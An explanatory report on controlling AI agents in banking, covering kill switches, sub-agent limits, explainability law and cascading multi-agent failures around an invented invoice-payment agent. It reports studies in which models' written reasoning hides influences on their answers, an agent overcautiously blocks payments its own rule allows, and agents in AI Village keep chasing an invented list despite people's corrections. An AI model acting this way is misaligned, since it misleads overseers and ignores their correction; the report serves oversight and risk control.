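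In the illustration, staff discover at eleven o'clock that the agent has been accepting forged amendments since nine. The agent sends 10,000 payments over an eight-hour day, so about 2,500 have gone out in that time. Other payments are queued, and some invoices are only partly checked.

**Pausing an agent** stops it from taking new steps but lets it keep its login and its place in each task. Staff can do this quickly and undo it easily, so it suits an alert that may turn out to be false. But a pause can leave a task half finished. For example, if the agent has paid an invoice but not yet marked it as paid, a clerk might pay it again. The payment system should therefore refuse a second payment for the same invoice, whoever requests it.

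**Revoking its access.** If an attacker may be controlling the agent, a pause isn't enough. Stephen T argues that deactivation must reach every credential, active session, tool and sub-agent. Sessions that are already open may continue to work after the login is cancelled. He wants firms to set a target for the time between the decision to stop and full deactivation, and to practise meeting it, as they already practise recovering from disasters. If the illustrative bank took 15 minutes, the agent could send about 310 more payments. If the bank held every outgoing payment for half an hour, it could still cancel all of these.

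**Reversing the agent's actions.** Stopping the agent does not recover payments already sent. The bank can cancel queued payments itself, but it has to ask the receiving banks to return the others, and the money may already be gone. It also has to correct anything else the agent changed, starting with supplier records, because clerks will rely on them. The action records show which of the 2,500 payments involved an amendment. Without the action records, staff would have to review every payment, which would take 125 hours at three minutes each.

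**Handing over to staff.** Clerks need a list that shows how far the agent got with each invoice. They also need time, since a department staffed for 200 reviews a day cannot process the remaining 7,500 invoices. The department could pay the invoices due that day and leave the rest, since most suppliers can wait a little. Clerks may also be out of practice. DIGIT lists workforce deskilling among the risks in the final guidance, and staff who have not matched an invoice for two years will be slow. The bank could have them process a few dozen by hand each week.

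Restricting an agent is sometimes better than stopping it completely. If the only problem is that the agent has become less accurate, the bank could let it keep drafting payments for clerks to send. Suppliers would get their money sooner than if the clerks had to draft the payments themselves.

Many banks may be unprepared for any of this. In a May 2026 survey of 230 US banking professionals by the compliance company Wolters Kluwer, which Stephen T cites, 34% named kill-switch protocols as the AI-related risk area their institution was least prepared for, and another 38% named reporting AI failures to regulators. The survey covered AI in general and relied on respondents' own impressions. If anything, the 34% figure understates the problem, because a bank that is even less prepared to report failures may also lack a working kill switch.

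### Agents that create other agents

Some agents can create sub-agents to handle part of a task, and limits on the first agent are of little use if its sub-agents can ignore them. Seranthaiya proposes "Action Authority Envelopes", technically enforced boundaries on what a system may do without approval. Any sub-agent would inherit the boundary of the agent that created it, so an agent could not gain new powers by creating another.

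The proposal is sensible, but inheritance needs a careful definition. Suppose the illustrative invoice agent may pay out $2 million a day and creates ten sub-agents. If each inherits its own $2 million limit, the group can pay out $20 million without any single agent exceeding its limit. The sub-agents must therefore share their parent's limit:

parent's payments + all sub-agents' payments ≤ parent's limit

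For other kinds of access, the parent's permissions should be the most a sub-agent can receive, not what it receives by default. Under least privilege, a sub-agent that only reads invoices would not receive permission to send payments, even though its parent has it.

The bank also has to judge what the sub-agents can do together. Seranthaiya points out that a chain of low-risk components can produce a high-risk action. One sub-agent might update supplier contacts, another confirm invoices with those contacts, and a third pay confirmed invoices. A fraudster who got the first to accept a false contact could then confirm his own invoice. Requiring approval for changes to contacts would stop the fraud earlier and more cheaply than requiring it for every payment.

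Inherited limits work only inside systems the bank controls. If the invoice agent asks a supplier's own agent to resend a document, the bank cannot set that agent's permissions or switch it off. Stephen T recommends that firms list outside agents separately from their own and apply different checks to them. The bank can still control what its own agent accepts from outside, and it should treat a message from a supplier's agent with the same suspicion as an emailed invoice.

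## Decisions that cannot be fully explained

A bank can approve, limit and stop an AI agent's payments without knowing why the agent chose them. But it needs reasons when a supplier disputes a decision, an auditor questions the agent's method, or a customer has a legal right to an explanation. Explainability is how well people can understand why a system produced a given output or action. In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board treats it as a matter of degree and as a means to accountability and legal compliance.

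The draft distinguishes explainability from transparency, which concerns what information a firm makes available and to whom. A developer could publish every number inside a language model and still be unable to explain how the model reached its decision on one invoice.

### Where the opacity comes from

One reason an agent's decisions cannot be fully explained is the complexity of the underlying model. A simple credit-scoring model might add 20 points for a steady job and subtract 15 for a missed payment, and anyone can check the sum. A language model passes text through billions of numerical values set during training, and nobody can point to the one that means "query large price differences". Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) argue in *The Agentic Regulator* that this complexity makes traditional explanation methods increasingly ineffective.

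The cause of an error can be hard to find in a long chain of steps, even if each step is easy to follow. In the three-agent version of the invoice example, a wrong payment may have started with a number the first agent misread.

Suppliers also withhold facts, such as what data they used to train a model or when they changed it. The Financial Stability Board reports that banks often know little about these matters, yet remain accountable for what the model does. A contract or law can sometimes make a supplier disclose facts it knows, but cannot make it explain internal workings it does not understand.

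### One wrongly blocked invoice

Suppose the invoice agent blocks a genuine invoice for $7,250 from the furniture supplier, which moved office and changed its email address last month. The agent uses a fraud-scoring tool that the bank buys from a vendor. The tool gives the invoice 86 out of 100, and the agent's instructions are to block anything above 80.

Staff could start with feature attribution, which divides a model's score among the facts (or "features") it used. SHAP, a common method, adds the facts one at a time, in different orders, and averages how much each one changes the score. Suppose a typical invoice scores 12. The new office address alone would raise the score to 40, the new email address alone to 30, and both together to 86.

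| Order in which SHAP adds the facts | Points from the office address | Points from the email address |
|---|---|---|
| Office address first | 28 | 46 |
| Email address first | 56 | 18 |
| Average | 42 | 32 |

The averages add up to 74, which is the gap between this invoice and a typical one. Staff now know that the score came from the supplier's new details and that the amount played no part, but they do not know whether the score was reasonable. The split between the two details is also less reliable than it looks, because companies that move often change both. The Financial Stability Board warns that such correlations can distort explanations and suggests combining two or more methods. Attribution also covers only the scoring tool, which was one step in the agent's work.

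The agent's written reasoning covers the whole task. Suppose it wrongly states that the agent held the payment because the amount was unusual for this supplier. This explanation is easy to read and sounds sensible, but if staff relied on it, they might raise the supplier's usual amount and then find that the agent blocked the next invoice too.

The action record is more useful here. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, recommends recording which tool an agent selected, what values it passed, what the tool returned, and which later steps used the result. In the example, the record shows that the agent fetched an old copy of the supplier file and reported the new address to the scoring tool as unverified. A clerk had verified the address two weeks earlier, so staff can correct the file and pay the invoice.

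Even the action record would not show the full cause if the vendor had changed its scoring model on Sunday without telling the bank. The same invoice might have scored 74 on Friday and gone through. The bank could detect the change by rescoring old invoices, but only the vendor could explain it.

### Whether written reasoning shows what drove an answer

Researchers have secretly influenced models' answers and checked whether the models' written reasoning mentions the influence. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without hints and then again with various hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer a written hint suggested. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

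It did so in 69.7% of cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently better. The rates also depended heavily on the type of hint.

| What the hint told the model | Share of cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
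| An expert professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The two lowest rates are the most worrying for a bank, because an invoice agent is more likely to see an email from a supposed senior manager, or a note on how it handled last month's invoice, than a stolen answer key.

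Young also compared the reasoning with the final answers that users see. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. These figures are rougher than the main results, but the gap is large. A bank that kept only its agent's final answers would lose much of the evidence.

The overall rate of 69.7% depends on how the cases are classified, and a second method gave 82.6% for the same cases. The hints were also unusually explicit, which may have made the models more likely to mention them. However, exam questions may understate how much the reasoning reveals in harder work. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which reasoning tended to be faithful when a model needed it to complete the task. It also cites evidence that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

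An agent's actions can also be compared with its reasoning. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), agents played poker in a simulator. In one part of the experiment, the agents wrote down their estimated chance of winning, the chance they needed to break even, the rule they were following and their decision. Their actions contradicted the stated decision in only 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

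Haiku's decisions were less consistent with its reasoning. In one hand, it estimated a 42% chance of winning when it needed only 16.7% to break even. It should have raised under the rule it had just written down, but it only matched the other player's bet. In a later run, Haiku misapplied its rule in 13.9% of decisions, and Wang reduced this to 6.8% by telling it to apply the rule mechanically. Nearly all of these errors were overcautious. A payment agent with the same tendency might confirm that an invoice had passed every check, restate its rule to pay such invoices, and still block the payment.

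Poker is very different from accounts payable, and the pattern varied between models. Of the errors Wang could classify, misapplied rules accounted for a third of Haiku's but only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's. The method is still useful to a bank, because software can check whether a decision follows from the agent's stated facts and rule without anyone understanding how the model works internally.

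Models were worse at explaining their financial predictions. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) had four small open models predict bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of financial licences. They asked each model whether each fact, such as a company's profit, had a positive, negative or neutral effect on its prediction, and compared the answers with SHAP. The models' average agreement with SHAP ranged from 25% to 57%, while guessing would give about 33%. The models seemed to answer based on what a fact's name suggested instead of how they had used it. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) found similar mismatches using loan records from the American lender LendingClub.

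These models had at most nine billion parameters and predicted poorly, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current models. They do show why a lender should not pass a model's stated reasons straight to a customer. Checking the reasons by attribution is possible but slow. On the loan data, AlMarri and colleagues needed about 440 runs of a language model to explain one prediction from 21 facts. At that rate, explaining 10,000 decisions a day would take 4.4 million runs, so a bank would have to reserve the method for samples and disputes.

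Researchers can also alter an agent's reasoning and see whether its answer changes. In one case from *Project Ariadne* (2026), they made an agent accept a false premise that denied human-caused climate change, but its final answer was almost identical to the original. The paper concludes that the reasoning was a justification after the fact. Ignoring the false premise gave a better answer, but a reviewer who read the reasoning would have expected a different answer.

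### What a logging rule should require

The experiments support keeping an agent's written reasoning, as the Financial Stability Board suggests, but investigators should use it only as a source of leads, not as proof of what caused a decision. Any mention of an improper influence deserves attention, but an influence may be present even if the reasoning never mentions it. If forged emails from a senior manager swayed the illustrative agent on 100 invoices, and the agent acknowledged them as often as Young's models acknowledged the professor, its reasoning would mention the emails in about 54 cases. An investigator who searched only the reasoning would miss the other 46 or so.

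A rule should therefore require firms to keep the action record alongside the reasoning, and to test the reasoning in disputed cases. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be more consistent with themselves, describes a suitable test. The tester changes the factor given as decisive in the reasoning and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. For the blocked furniture invoice, staff could lower the amount to a normal one for the supplier and run the case again. If the agent still blocked the invoice in repeated runs, the stated reason would be wrong. Staff could then mark the new address as verified and see whether the payment went through.

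The rule should also require the agent to state its decision, and the facts behind it, in a fixed format. When Wang used a crude program to find decisions in the agents' free text, agents using two of the models appeared to contradict their own decisions 22% to 26% of the time. Nearly all of these apparent contradictions came from the program misreading the text. A supervisor who compared banks by searching their agents' prose could make the same mistake.

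Rewarding agents for neat explanations could make those explanations more persuasive without making them more accurate. *Position* suggests using tests like the one above in training, to reward explanations that predict behaviour.

### More explainable systems or extra safeguards

The Financial Stability Board recommends that firms use more explainable AI where this is appropriate and feasible. Otherwise, they should consider compensating controls, which are safeguards against a weakness the firm cannot remove, such as poor explainability. According to DIGIT, the final version keeps this approach.

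The draft's compensating controls include tighter limits on use, more testing, better data governance, comparison with another model and closer human oversight. If these cannot reduce the risk to a level the firm accepts, the firm should consider a more explainable system, or one without AI, even if that system performs worse. Under the draft, limited explainability is more acceptable in some fraud detection than in lending or insurance, where a decision can greatly affect a customer.

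An annex to the draft describes a retail lender whose new machine-learning model performs somewhat better than its existing non-AI model. The new model combines hundreds of facts in ways that staff do not understand. Consumer-compliance experts find that some of these facts correlate with characteristics the lender is not allowed to use, so the lender removes those facts. It also sets a higher performance standard, monitors the model closely, applies attribution methods and keeps the old model running for comparison.

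In another example, an insurer uses a language model to help staff process claims. The vendor admits that it does not fully understand how the model reaches its outputs. The insurer has the model draw on company documents and show its reasoning, but knows that this reasoning may be inaccurate. It therefore gives the model to only some of its claims staff at first, has qualified people check the output, and sends none of it directly to customers.

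These controls limit the harm from a bad decision without explaining it. The bank in the example could have a clerk review every invoice the agent blocks. The furniture supplier would then get paid even if nobody worked out why the score was 86.

If a system is opaque because of its supplier, firms can ask for more information. Some large banks described in the draft request standard disclosures from vendors, use contracts to require notice of changes, and watch vendors' release notes for new AI features. If the disclosures are incomplete, they may do extra testing or obtain an indemnity, a promise to cover certain losses. An indemnity would compensate the bank after a bad model change but would not reveal what had changed, and banks with little bargaining power may not get one. The draft allows that a firm may have to reject the product.

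The main argument for this flexible approach is that opaque systems sometimes work better. Suppose an opaque fraud model catches 90 of every 100 frauds and a simple one catches 80. Requiring the simple one would let through ten more frauds in every 100, and being able to explain its decisions would do little for the victims. Explainability is also a matter of degree, so a ban on opaque systems would need a dividing line that regulators could defend as models changed.

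The case for barring opaque systems from some decisions is strongest when the people harmed have little power to challenge the outcome. Extra testing can help a lender wrongly refuse fewer applicants, but it does not show why any particular applicant was wrongly refused. The Financial Stability Board leaves each firm to decide how much risk is acceptable, even when its customers bear much of the harm. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that an explanation produced after the fact cannot match an opaque model perfectly, and that simpler models are often just as accurate. She suggested barring opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

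Rudin's condition is sensible for lending. The lender in the annex gains only "somewhat better performance" from a model whose soundness it cannot fully assess. Supervisors could require the lender to show that this gain justifies the loss of clear reasons. The case for a ban is much weaker for the invoice agent, since a person can release a wrongly blocked payment the same day.

Independent checks would help under either approach. Kurshan and colleagues propose layers of control run by firms, regulators and outside auditors, so that a firm would not be the only judge of its own models. However, some of these controls would also be AI agents and could be just as hard to explain. Project Noor, led by the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, aims to give supervisors a prototype for examining which factors influenced a bank's model, which could help them check the bank's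 explanation for themselves.

### Who owes an explanation to whom

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses an applicant to give the main specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on a credit report must also say so and identify the agency that supplied it. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position in 2022 that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. A lender therefore cannot lawfully use an algorithm to refuse applicants if it cannot identify the reasons for the refusals.

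An action record would help the lender prepare its notice but would not normally be enough. It might show that an agent fetched an applicant's income and debts and received a score of 540, but not which of these led to the refusal. The agent's written reasoning might include a reason, but that reason could be wrong. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) recommends keeping formal attribution as the primary explanation in credit and using language models to put the results into words.

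The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows a company to make solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person only in certain circumstances, such as with the person's explicit consent. The person can generally ask for human intervention and contest the decision, and is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU's Court of Justice clarified this entitlement in February 2025, in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, so an agent's full action record would probably not be enough either. The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far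 different personal data would have changed the result. A company can produce this explanation by changing one fact and running the case again. The company cannot refuse to explain simply by citing trade secrets. It must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

The EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI, including credit assessments. A person has this right if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on her that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The firm that used the system must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the data-protection rule, this right can apply even if a human made the final decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Lenders will probably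 not have to comply until the high-risk rules begin in December 2027.

| Law | Who owes the explanation | Who can receive it | Would an action record be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit laws | The lender | A refused applicant | No, the lender must give the main reasons |
| EU data-protection law | The company responsible for the automated decision | The person it concerns | No, the explanation must be concise and intelligible |
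| EU AI Act | The firm using the high-risk system | A person significantly affected | Only in part, since it may not show the main elements of the decision |

None of these laws would entitle the furniture company to an explanation of its blocked invoice. It did not apply for credit, EU data-protection law protects people, not companies, and paying suppliers is not a high-risk use under the AI Act. A self-employed carpenter might have a claim under data-protection law if the agent blocked his invoice without human involvement and the delay seriously affected his income. The bank would still have good reason to tell the furniture company that it had used an old copy of the company's details. The company could then check that the bank had corrected them before it sent another invoice.

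## How one agent's error spreads through connected systems

When the illustrative invoice agent relied on an old copy of a supplier's details, one payment was late, and staff could release it the same day. An error can do more damage when one agent's output becomes another agent's input. Even a misread digit can then start a cascading failure, in which a failure in one component causes failures in others that depend on it.

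### From a smudged scan to a wrong forecast

Suppose the bank in the invented example divides its invoice work among three agents and adds a fourth, which forecasts how much cash the bank will need to pay suppliers. All four share a memory that holds notes on every invoice and supplier. A cleaning company sends a scanned invoice for $3,600, its usual monthly charge for 120 hours at $30 an hour.

1. The reading agent mistakes a smudge for a zero and saves the amount as $36,000. Its note does not mention that the scan was poor.
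2. The matching agent finds a standing order for cleaning, which has no fixed amount, and a record that the cleaners came. It takes the amount from memory without opening the scan and marks the invoice "confirmed".
3. The payment agent finds a confirmed invoice from a long-standing supplier whose account number has not changed. It sends $36,000.
4. The forecasting agent averages the last three payments ($3,600, $3,600 and $36,000) and saves $14,400 as the expected monthly charge.

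None of the bank's approval triggers applies, because the amount is below $50,000, the supplier is not new, and there is no order amount to compare it with. The cleaning company may well return the extra $32,400. The forecast could cause trouble for longer. If the matching agent uses it to judge next month's invoice, a fraudulent bill for $14,000 will look normal.

The error grew partly because each agent trusted the one before it. The matching agent's "confirmed" meant an order existed, but the payment agent treated it as confirmation of the amount. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar misunderstanding in a hypothetical power cut. One agent reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. A second agent announces that power is back, and the surge in demand causes another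 blackout.

Shared memory can preserve an error after the original task ends. *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI* (Henderson and Nagpal, 2025), an early draft of OWASP's entry on the subject, warns that correcting bad data is not enough, because agents may have saved plans based on it. In the illustration, staff who corrected the $36,000 would still have to find the $14,400.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes a case from mid-2025 in AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and files. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked another agent to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although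 people repeatedly told them it was not real.

Speed matters most when an agent saves a wrong rule instead of a single wrong fact. The agents in this example handle 1,250 invoices an hour. If a tenth are scans and the reading agent has wrongly concluded that scans always omit a zero, about 125 wrong amounts enter the shared memory every hour.

Retries can multiply the harm. If the payment system is slow to reply, the payment agent may send the same instruction again. With three retries and no check for duplicates, the cleaners would receive $144,000.

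Finally, nobody compared the payment with the scan. Reid and colleagues call this a "task verification gap", in which each agent checks its own part of the work but none checks the result against the original task.

### What counts as a cascade

OWASP (2025) lists cascading failures among ten risks for agents. Its definition, which the security vendor Adversa AI quotes in *Cascading failures in agentic AI*, concerns "the propagation and amplification of faults rather than their origin". The original fault may be an attack or an honest mistake. The misread scan would count as a cascading failure only once the wrong amount affected the other agents' work.

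*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, uses OWASP's list to label incidents. It applies the cascade label when a fault spreads beyond its origin across agents, sessions, workflows or a fleet. Of the 451 incidents within the list's scope, 350 have more than one label, so an incident can count as both a hijacked goal and a cascade. This is sensible because preventing the first fault and limiting its spread usually require different controls. The registry warns against using its labels to estimate real-world risk.

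The 2025 analysis by Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute describes a narrower category called "cascading reliability failures". These begin when one agent makes an unexpected mistake and grow as other agents accept the result and build on it. In an invented example, a manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units as 105,000. Other agents then order materials, rearrange the factory and book trucks for the false total.

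The analysis mainly concerns unreliable models within one organisation. It treats some related problems as separate failure modes, including conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's mistakes, and monoculture collapse, in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. The institute's 2026 report adds a gradual drift in agents' assumptions, which can start without an error.

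*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a broader 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, was published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems. It identifies miscoordination, conflict and collusion as the three main failure modes. Cascades, which are not on that list, fit better under the report's seven "risk factors", which explain how failures arise. The closest factor is network effects, which the foundation's *New Report* summarises as small changes in a network that cause dramatic shifts in behaviour.

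This approach can cover failures in which no agent makes a mistake. Hammond and colleagues mention two simple pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other's prices in 2011 until both offered a biology textbook for $24 million, though each may have followed its instructions perfectly.

Mohanty uses "cascade" in another sense, to mean harm that spreads from individuals to organisations, society, nations and international relations. Mohanty describes a fictional bank where an attacker tricks an onboarding agent into creating false accounts. A credit agent accepts these as genuine and approves loans, and a third agent pays out the money.

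| Account | What it treats as a cascade | The misread cleaning invoice |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Any fault that spreads or grows beyond its origin | Counts once other agents use the wrong amount |
| Gradient Institute, 2025 | One agent's mistake that others accept and build on | Counts |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | No separate failure mode; closest to network effects | A coordination failure that the connections made worse |
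| Mohanty | Harm that reaches further groups of people | Counts only if the harm spreads beyond the bank |

OWASP's definition is the most useful for a bank's incident records, since staff often have to contain a failure before they know whether an attacker caused it. The Gradient Institute's categories are better for investigating the cause afterwards, because different causes need different fixes. For example, replacing one of two identical models might help with a shared weakness, but it would not clarify what "confirmed" means.

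### How much a check improves a long chain

If each of 50 steps succeeds 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, all 50 succeed with probability 0.99^50, or 61%. Suppose a check after each step catches and corrects 90% of errors. The error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance that all 50 succeed rises to 0.999^50, or 95%. In general, if each of *n* steps goes wrong with probability *p*, and a check corrects a share *c* of the errors:

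chance that every step ends correctly = (1 − *p*(1 − *c*))^*n*

The gain shrinks if the checker is prone to the same errors as the agent. Suppose the checker misses every error of a kind it would make itself but catches 90% of the rest.

| Share of errors in a shared blind spot | Share of all errors caught | Chance that all 50 steps end correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 95% |
| A quarter | 67.5% | 85% |
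| Half | 45% | 76% |
| All | 0% | 61% |

Blind spots of this kind seem to be common. In a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, cited in the Gradient Institute's 2026 report, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Suppose a second model rereads each invoice and raises an alert if its answer differs from the first model's. If it misreads half of the invoices that the first model misreads, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it misses 30% of the first model's errors. The chance of 50 correct steps is then 86%.

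The same report also cites evidence that models move towards the view of other agents even when that view is wrong. It therefore recommends blind voting, in which each agent answers before seeing the others' answers.

The position of a check also matters, because a final checker that sees only "confirmed, $36,000" is unlikely to notice the smudge. If a single check at the end did catch 90% of the chains that contain an error, it would work as well as 50 checks along the way, and 96% of chains would end correctly (the 61% without an error plus nine tenths of the other 39%). The bank in this example would do best to compare each payment with the original invoice just before sending it, and to use cheaper checks earlier to avoid wasted work.

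### What experiments have found

In one set of experiments, errors spread to almost every agent. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, studied six widely used frameworks for building multi-agent systems. They planted a false claim and counted the agents that repeated or relied on it without explicitly rejecting it. They also compared different ways of connecting the agents.

| How the agents were connected | Share that had adopted the claim by the end |
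|---|---|
| Through a central agent | 100% |
| Directly to one another, with no centre | 98% |
| In successive layers | 92% |
| In layers, with extra links within each layer | 82% |

These figures measure how far a planted claim spreads, not how often agents make such mistakes on their own. The results may also depend on the tasks and on how the agents share information, so a bank could not choose a layout from the table alone.

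Xie and colleagues also derived a condition for a small error to grow:

*β* × *ρ* > *δ*

Here *β* is the chance that an agent adopts a false claim from another agent in one round, and *δ* is the rate at which agents drop it. The spectral radius, *ρ*, measures how strongly the network feeds back on itself. If every agent reads the output of *k* others, *ρ* equals *k*. For the network with no centre, the researchers estimated *β* at 0.37 and *δ* at 0.025. With three agents that each read the other two, the left side would be 0.74, about 30 times the right side.

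The condition is less useful for simple systems. In a strictly one-way chain, nothing returns to an earlier agent, so *ρ* is zero, but an error can still pass from the first agent to the last and cause a wrong payment. The condition is more relevant once the forecasting agent in the example influences the matching agent, because each month's mistake can then affect the next month.

Agents can also stop errors. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested three of Alibaba's Qwen models in six multi-agent workflows and ten knowledge and reasoning settings. They measured whether individual agents amplified, weakened or corrected faulty input, and used this to predict how errors would affect the whole system. The predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual results, where 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical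 method.

The illustrative bank's pre-release test gives one agent a wrong total. The bank could run this test on all four agents, then put its strongest checks after those that make errors worse. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) proposes a score for a whole chain of agents, which is below one if errors shrank overall and above one if they grew.

Errors also depend on how agents pass on information. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) studied systems in which a planner decides what to do, an executor does it and a critic reviews the result. Structured handovers with saved records markedly improved accuracy. But according to the Gradient Institute's 2026 report, Barrak found that a flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and that later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

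Barrak measured both how often agents repaired errors and how often they did harm. Both matter because a critic can spoil a correct answer. If a share *a* of the answers is correct, and the critic repairs a share *r* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *h* of the right ones:

accuracy after review = *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

Suppose 90% of the answers are correct and the critic fixes 40% of the wrong ones. If it spoils 2% of the correct ones, accuracy rises to 92.2%. If it spoils 5%, accuracy falls to 89.5%, and the bank would do better without the critic. The more accurate the first agent is, the smaller the share of correct answers a critic can spoil before it lowers overall accuracy.

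*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined security flaws in agent-written software that had passed its tests. In the multi-agent cases, the reviewing agent rarely flagged a flaw before it reached the final product. Some flaws began during planning, when one agent left out a security requirement and the others built what the plan described.

In the study, single agents more often produced incomplete defences, which had an average risk score of 17.7. Multi-agent systems more often introduced new flaws, which averaged 8.0. These averages do not show which design is safer overall, because that also depends on how many flaws each produces.

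Reid and colleagues cite a study that attributed roughly a third of multi-agent failures to poor coordination, such as an agent withholding information or failing to ask for clarification. Adding agents can still improve results, particularly when they receive clear information and have different weaknesses from the agents they check.

### Containing an error and paying for it

The cheapest control may be to use fewer agents. Reid and colleagues advise firms to consider whether a task needs an autonomous agent. Ordinary software can multiply 120 hours by $30, so the bank in the example doesn't need a language model for that check.

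**Isolation** limits which systems an error can reach. Henderson and Nagpal recommend strict boundaries between agents, including separate permissions and network access. The bank could let the forecasting agent learn only from payments at least 30 days old, which would give staff time to find the mistake. The forecasts would be slower to reflect a genuine price rise.

**Validation at handovers** means checking information before the next agent uses it. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents pass information in a form with set fields instead of free text. In their hypothetical example, a chatbot asks another agent to book a flight but doesn't mention the departure airport. The second agent guesses, and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. With a form, the second agent would find the departure field empty and ask for the airport.

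For the cleaning invoice, the form could require the hours, the hourly rate and the total. A simple rule would then reject the $36,000 figure. The form should also state where each figure came from and whether anyone has verified it. But an agent could still fill every field with plausible errors.

These checks also delay correct work. If the checks at each of three handovers wrongly stop 1% of invoices, clerks have to review about 300 a day, which takes 15 hours at three minutes each. The bank could reduce this work by applying the strictest checks only to the amount and the account number.

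**Spending and rate limits** reduce the loss from errors that get through. If the bank capped each supplier's monthly total at twice its highest previous month, the cleaners could receive no more than $7,200 without approval, though a genuine bill for extra work might also have to wait. The bank would need to base the cap on verified payments. Otherwise, a single payment of $36,000 would raise the next cap to $72,000.

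**Circuit breakers** pause activity automatically when it crosses a set limit, whereas a person normally decides when to use a kill switch. SecureFlag, a security company, lists warning signs that a breaker could use, including rapid spread, repeated identical requests and agents looping between the same actions. The bank might pause payments if more than 20 in an hour exceed twice the supplier's usual amount. If the reading agent were adding a zero to 125 invoices an hour, the breaker would stop it after about ten minutes, but it would not stop the single cleaning payment. An hour-long false alarm would hold up 1,250 payments, most of them correct.

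**Rollback** returns a system to an earlier state that staff believe was sound. Henderson and Nagpal recommend keeping old versions of agents' memory and checking where each entry came from. Restoring the whole memory is simple, but if the bank discovered the error after three days, it would lose its notes on 30,000 invoices. With a record of which entries depended on the $36,000, staff could correct only those, though neither method would recover the money.

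Xie and colleagues tested a control that traces claims in this way. Their software follows each claim through the agents' messages and intervenes when a false one starts to spread, without changing how the agents work together. It kept the error from taking hold by the end of at least 89% of runs. That is a large improvement, but a bank would still need a payment limit for the errors the software misses.

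**Drills** show whether these controls work together. Henderson and Nagpal recommend introducing faults before deployment. Staff at the illustrative bank could put a wrong amount into a copy of the shared memory, then measure how far it spreads and how long they take to find every entry that depends on it. The test requires a realistic copy of all four agents and the systems they use, which is expensive to maintain. The bank could start with one drill on payments, because mistakes there are the hardest to reverse.

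If the bank could afford only two of these controls, handover checks and spending limits would be the best choices. The checks would stop the cleaning error early, and the limits would reduce the loss from errors that nobody anticipated.

### Whether to assess the whole chain

The agents in the cleaning example can together send a large sum because of one smudge, even though each looks fairly safe by itself. The reading agent cannot send money, the matching agent only labels invoices, the payment agent pays only confirmed ones, and the forecasting agent only produces a number.

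Seranthaiya, who proposed inherited limits for sub-agents, argues that firms should treat the handover between agents, rather than the model, as the main unit of risk, and judge a system's importance by what the whole chain can do. He argues that banks tend to list and validate models one by one and give each its own owner, so nobody may be responsible for risks that arise between them.

The same problem affects explanations. Accurate accounts of what the reading agent and the payment agent each did may not explain the payment, because neither account shows what was lost between the two agents. Seranthaiya wants firms to be able to reconstruct what each agent passed on, changed or left out.

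The Financial Stability Board recommends in its June draft that firms assess the importance and risk of each AI use case. The assessment could cover the whole chain if the bank treats "paying suppliers" as one use case. If the bank registers the four agents as separate uses, it could approve all of them without noticing what they can do together. Supervisors should therefore ask how a firm decides where one use case ends and another begins.

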